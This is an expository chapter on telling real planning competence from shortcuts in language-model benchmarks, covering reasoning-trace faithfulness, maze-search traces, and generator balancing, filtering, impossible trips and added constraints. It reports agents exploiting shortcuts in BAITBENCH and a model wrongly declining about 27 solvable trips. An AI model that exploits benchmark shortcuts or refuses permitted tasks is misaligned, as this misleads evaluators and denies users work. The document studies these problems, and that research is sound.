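A model's written reasoning can reveal a shortcut even when its answer is correct. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three models on puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. They asked each model to state its rule as well as its answer. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead reached the correct answer by taking the least frequent colours, sorting them by their arbitrary code numbers and returning the second smallest.

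In more than 90% of the cases Beger and colleagues examined, the model's answer matched its stated rule, even when the answer was wrong. A model could still reach an answer another way and then write a rule that fits it. To test a stated rule for planning tasks, a researcher could turn it into a program and check whether the program predicts the model's plans on new tasks, including its mistakes.

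Path-finding allows a stricter test, because a program can check every step of a written search. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to solve mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Some models learned to write only the path. Others learned to write a record of how the search method A* explored the maze, followed by the path. A third group trained on shuffled data in which each maze came with the search record of a different maze.

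| What the model learned to write before the path | Valid paths | Valid search records among those |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | – |
| A search of the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| A search of a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

The third group of models wrote searches unrelated to the mazes they were solving, yet found slightly more valid paths than the models trained on correct searches. Writing something first helped, but the text did not describe how the models found their paths. Even models trained on correct searches became less reliable on harder mazes. In a separate test with less training data, they solved 16.2% of the mazes that needed the longest searches, and only about half of those solutions came after a valid search record.

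These were small models trained on unusual data, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning of large models is equally meaningless. The standard for a valid record was also strict, since one wrong step among thousands of tokens made it invalid. But the study does show that a valid plan preceded by what looks like a search doesn't prove that the model searched.

The length of a model's reasoning is also weak evidence of whether it used a shortcut. On mazes of the kind used in training, the length of the written record tracked the length of the A* search almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98). On a different kind of maze, the correlation fell to 0.02. This is a reason to be cautious about Gemini 3 Pro's block-stacking results, where the reasoning grew steadily with the length of the plan.

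A model can also state the task correctly and then fail to act on it. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to restate the task before each action. In one run it correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer. Agents can also question a shortcut more often and still use it. Among the BAITBENCH pairs in which an agent used a shortcut both with and without the extra instruction, the share of agents that openly questioned the shortcut's validity rose from 9.7% without the instruction to 26.5% with it.

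The absence of a stated doubt or rule is not conclusive either. GPT-5.6 Sol returned a median of only 106 characters of analysis in the "xxxx" experiment, which leaves little room to mention one. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also examined the internal activity of nine open models and found that they often settled on an answer before their written reasoning reached it.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies which found that a model's written reasoning tends to reflect its actual process when the model needs that reasoning to perform well. Models often need it for long planning tasks. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 could trace star-graph arms of at most seven nodes, so it probably relies partly on its written steps to solve much longer problems.

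*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes changing a step that should matter and checking whether the answer changes as expected. In the nine-city task, a researcher could take a model's reasoning, replace "Rome to Lima is on the list" with "Rome to Lima is not on the list", and let the model continue. If the new route still includes that flight, the sentence probably had little influence on the route. If the model chooses another flight between regions, it did use the sentence, but it may still have grouped the cities by region before checking any flights.

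## Building tasks on which the shortcut fails

Researchers have to repeat behavioural checks for every new model. Benchmark designers can avoid some of that work by changing the tasks so that a known shortcut fails. The table lists four ways to do this. Tightly coupled constraints and plan-quality scores, both discussed earlier, also expose some shortcuts.

| Control | What changes | What it protects against | Main cost |
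|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing | The generator stops favouring a known rule | That rule | Other regularities may remain |
| Filtering | The designer drops tasks that a known rule solves | That rule | Fewer and stranger tasks |
| Unsolvable tasks | Some tasks have no valid plan | Always returning a plan | Models may refuse solvable tasks |
| New constraints | Each task gets its own extra rules | A fixed recipe | Tasks also become longer |

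### Balancing the generator

Balancing means changing the generator so that a known rule succeeds no more often than chance. One version of the nine-city trip is balanced against region grouping because every pair of cities is equally likely to have a flight.

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, balanced a path-finding task. The model receives a network of one-way links, a start node and a goal node, and has to name the next node on a path to the goal. A simple random generator rarely produced tasks that required looking more than two steps ahead. The balanced generator lets the designer choose the number of steps, L, and then builds each network in five stages:

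1. Lay a chain of L links from the start to the goal.
2. Add other branches from the start, each L or L + 1 links long, so that a wrong branch doesn't end early.
3. Add a chain of links that leads into the start.
4. Add extra nodes with varying numbers of links, including a few with many.
5. Shuffle the node numbers.

Without the third and fourth stages, the start would have no incoming links and every other node would have exactly one. A model could then trace back from the goal without having to choose between links.

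Saparov and colleagues trained one small transformer on the simple random networks, one on star graphs and one on balanced networks. The model trained on balanced networks did almost perfectly on new tasks from all three generators. The model trained on simple networks did badly when it had to look further ahead, even at distances that had occasionally appeared in its training. Even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the balanced model searched, so the researchers examined its internal computation. They found that each layer extended the set of nodes the model had identified as reachable from each node, which is a form of search. However, a model trained on balanced tasks with up to 12 steps could manage 13 and 14 but no more.

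A designer can only balance the features that someone has noticed. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li et al., 2022) studies logic puzzles that give some facts and if-then rules and ask whether a statement follows from them. Adding a rule can never make a provable statement unprovable, so puzzles with more rules tend to have the answer "yes". Because this pattern comes from logic itself, even a more careful generator would produce it unless the designer corrected for it. In one generator, "yes" was the more common answer whenever a puzzle had over 40 rules. The researchers removed this clue for puzzles with up to 80 rules, but they argue that there are potentially countless others and that removing them all together is infeasible.

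Testing on a second generator can reveal clues that nobody has identified. Zhang and colleagues wrote two generators that could each produce every puzzle in the same range. One chose the facts and rules first and then worked out the answers, while the other chose the answers first. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on puzzles from the first generator. On puzzles that required six steps of reasoning, it scored 95.5% on those from the first generator and 57.3% on those from the second. The second generator's puzzles were learnable, since a model trained on them scored 99.0%. The researchers also set BERT's weights by hand so that it solved every puzzle, which rules out a lack of capacity as the cause of the low score. Training on both generators did not solve the problem, as the score on six-step puzzles fell to 55.2% after a small change to the second generator.

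### Filtering and its cost

Filtering removes every task that a known rule solves, without changing the task generator. The designer doesn't need to understand why the rule works, and the rule is certain to score zero on the remaining tasks.

The cost is a smaller benchmark. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks, and two independent rules solve 70% and 60% of them. The share that neither rule solves is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%, which leaves 120 tasks. For a model that scores about 50% on n tasks, the 95% margin of error is

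1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

The margin of error grows from 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 tasks to 8.9 with 120. The designer would have to generate about 8,300 tasks to have 1,000 left after filtering. In practice, two rules often succeed on similar tasks. If the weaker rule solved only tasks that the stronger one also solved, 300 of the original 1,000 would remain, while none would remain if the two overlapped as little as possible.

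Filtering also skews the benchmark towards unusual cases. In the nine-city task with dense regions, the best grouping rule is to travel from Europe through South America to East Asia, which fails on only 0.45% of tasks. A designer who removed the tasks this rule solves would have to generate about 224,000 tasks to keep 1,000. In 87% of the kept tasks, South America would have no flights at all to Europe or none to East Asia, which happens in only 0.4% of the original tasks. A score on the filtered set would therefore be a poor measure of performance on ordinary trips. The filtered set would also have its own shortcut, since grouping the cities with Europe or East Asia in the middle would solve more than 99% of it.

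Designers of language benchmarks have often used a trained model instead of a handwritten rule to filter tasks. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) describes the result as an arms race. The first models tested on the filtered common-sense benchmark HellaSWAG scored 47%, and later ones reached 93%. On WinoGrande, a similar benchmark, scores rose from 79% to 90%. Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that larger models keep finding subtler regularities, although the scores alone can't rule out real improvement. Filtering with a model also removes tasks that the model solved by the intended reasoning.

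A designer can avoid most of these drawbacks by keeping all the tasks and labelling the ones each rule solves. The score on the 120 difficult tasks is just as uncertain as before, but readers can compare it with the score on the other 880.

### Tasks with no valid plan

*TREK* includes impossible trips, so any rule that always returns a plan will fail on them. Of its 800 trips, 533 are solvable and 267 are provably impossible. In 89 of the impossible trips, the request names a hotel, attraction or type of car that doesn't exist. In another 89, a required leg has no direct flight, and in the remaining 89, the budget is too low.

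The generator sets each budget from the cost of a plan that meets the trip's requirements. About half of the solvable trips have a budget 2% to 10% above the cost of the cheapest such plan, and the rest have a budget 35% to 80% above it. For trips meant to be impossible because of cost, the budget is at least 8% below the lowest achievable total. The scoring program then checks that each trip is solvable or impossible as intended.

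A model gets credit for a refusal only if it gives the right cause. A program that always answered "the budget is too low" would therefore get credit on a third of the impossible trips. A plan for a solvable trip has to pass every test that applies, including those for opening hours, travel times and whether the bookings suit the type of traveller. The table compares that fixed refusal with six of the 15 models tested.

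| Solver | Solvable trips | Impossible trips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 46.2% | 97.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 17.1% | 93.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.9% | 91.0% |
| Nova-Pro | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| Nova-2-Lite | 2.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.4% | 23.2% |
| Always "the budget is too low" | 0.0% | 33.3% |

The impossible trips penalise models that return a plan anyway, but a high score on them is weak evidence of planning. The prompt lists the three possible causes, and a model can confirm a missing hotel or flight with a single search. DeepSeek-V3.2 refused correctly 91.0% of the time even though it could plan very few of the solvable trips. Trips that are impossible only because several bookings conflict would better test whether a model looks ahead. The paper suggests conflicts over opening hours as an extension.

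Low scores on the solvable trips are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 most often failed to meet the needs implied by the traveller's type, which happened on 53.7% of the trips where this test applied. Its next most common failure, not allowing enough travel time, affected 13.3%. The scoring program uses a fixed list of suitable facilities for each type of traveller. A hotel for a photographer, for example, should offer scenic rooms, sunrise calls or photography packages. The prompt instructs models to infer these needs, so a sensible plan can fail because it doesn't match the list.

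Including impossible tasks can also make a model refuse too often. GPT-5.6 misjudged whether a trip was possible on about 35 of 800 trips (4.4%). It lost credit on only eight impossible trips, so it apparently failed to offer a plan for at least 27 solvable ones.

### Constraints generated for each task

CoPE's handwritten constraints often left the table rule for Blocksworld intact. *LEXICON* (Mantenoglou, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) generates constraints automatically and chooses each one to rule out a particular plan. Its generator first uses a planning program to find a shortest plan for an ordinary task. It then looks for a constraint that this plan would break, checks that the constraint neither contradicts nor repeats earlier ones, and adds it to the task. Finally, a planning program solves the new version, which confirms that a valid plan exists and gives the length of the shortest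 one.

In one example, an agent has to reach a red ball in another room. The shortest plan takes four actions and goes through a green door. To find a constraint that must hold throughout the plan, the generator looks for a fact that is true at the start but becomes false during this plan. The green door starts out locked and is then unlocked, so the generator requires it to stay locked. With this constraint and a requirement to move a box to another room, the shortest plan takes 14 actions.

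The benchmark covers five domains, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and adds between one and ten constraints to each task. In Blocksworld, OpenAI's o3 found a shortest plan for 76% of tasks with one constraint, 30% with three, 26% with five, 10% with seven and none with ten. Most of the models tested failed to produce even a valid plan for more than half the tasks with ten constraints. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

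New constraints protect against memorised plans, because the designer can generate a fresh set for every test. This takes between one and 100 seconds of computing time per task. The fall in o3's score doesn't show that it had relied on a fixed recipe, because extra constraints also make the plans longer and give the model more text to interpret. A useful comparison would add constraints that the original shortest plan already satisfies, which would lengthen the text without lengthening the plan.

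A constraint can rule out the shortest plan without ruling out the shortcut. Suppose block A is on B, C is alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on C. The shortest plan moves A straight to C. Requiring A to be on the table at some point makes that plan invalid, but the table rule already puts A on the table first. Its two-move plan, which was one move longer than necessary, is now the shortest possible. A designer therefore has to run the known rules again after adding constraints.

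### Harder for a solver program

Designers sometimes make a benchmark more demanding by choosing tasks that are harder for a solver program, but this may do nothing to remove a shortcut. If each region in the nine-city task had ten cities instead of three, the number of possible orders would rise from 362,880 to about 2.7 × 10³², far too many to try one by one. But each border would also have 100 possible flights instead of nine, so the best grouping rule would almost never fail.

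Verma (2026), in *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, tested whether difficulty for a solver predicts difficulty for a language model. The models had to decide whether a logical formula could be made true. In the main comparison, each formula describes a network whose links are either on or off, and specifies for each node whether the number of its links that are on must be odd or even. The number must be odd at an odd number of nodes, so the total over all nodes would have to be odd. But each link that is on is counted at two nodes, which makes the total even, so the formula cannot be made true.

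Verma compared densely interconnected networks with ladder-shaped ones, keeping the number of conditions per link almost the same. The solver Glucose ran into about three times as many dead ends on the interconnected networks as on the ladders when the formulas had 12 variables, and 51 times as many when they had about 60. A solver that could recognise the counting argument would find both kinds easy at any size.

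| Model | Interconnected (harder for Glucose) | Ladder (easier for Glucose) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18% | 38% | +20 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 22% | −32 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30% | 47% | +17 points |

If difficulty for the solver carried over to the models, all three should have done better on the ladders. Llama 4 did much worse on them, and the average difference was only 1.7 points, small enough to be due to chance. This is limited evidence from a mild test, because the formulas had only 12 to 30 variables, and at 24 variables the number of dead ends Glucose reached differed by a factor of less than four between the two kinds of network. The models also gave only a yes-or-no answer, which they could guess. A program that always answered "impossible" would score 100% on both kinds of network and 75% on Verma's full set of 243 formulas, where none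 of the three models reached 50%.

Another test changed how formulas were written without changing their difficulty in principle. Verma took five formulas that ask whether pigeons can each have their own hole when there is one more pigeon than there are holes. Llama 3.3 answered all five correctly in their standard form. When Verma renumbered the variables and shuffled the order, the model's accuracy fell to 6.7%. These formulas are known to be hard for standard solvers, but Llama 3.3's success depended on how they were written. Llama 4 did badly on both versions, so the effect doesn't apply to every model.

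### The objection from realism

Balanced tasks can be unlike anything a planner would meet in practice. Real airlines fly more often within regions, and a traveller who ignored this would waste time. Removing the pattern from a benchmark could leave a useful skill unmeasured, or even give higher scores to models that make less use of real-world knowledge.

Schwartz and Stanovsky make a similar argument about language. People rely on default assumptions, such as that an elephant is taller than a zebra, unless told otherwise. A dataset that balances out every such assumption would discourage models from learning them. *TREK* includes an example of this conflict between a benchmark and the real world. Nova-Pro planned a visit to the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul and failed the task because the benchmark's invented database doesn't contain it. The penalty was fair because the prompt had told models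 to use only places from the database, but the suggestion would be good advice for a real tourist.

The objection is weaker when the task supplies all the relevant facts. Default assumptions are useful for filling gaps, but the flight list in the nine-city task is complete. A model that assumes there is a flight from Paris to Rome when the list doesn't include one has made a mistake, even if the assumption is reasonable.

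Designers can also keep the realistic tasks and report a balanced set beside them. The best grouping rule scores 99.6% on the nine-city trips with regions and 6.0% on those without. A solver that tries grouping first, and searches the flight list when that fails, would solve nearly all the trips in both sets. The balanced set therefore penalises a model only for having no method besides grouping. With 500 tasks in each set, a difference of less than about six points between two scores near 50% could be due to chance. The two sets also need to be similar in other ways, such as the number of valid routes.

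A planner that has to look up flights one at a time has more reason to use regions, because they help it decide where to search first. On such tasks, the designer could count searches as well as valid plans. A model that uses geography well should need fewer searches on the realistic map and still find a route on the balanced map if it has enough searches left.
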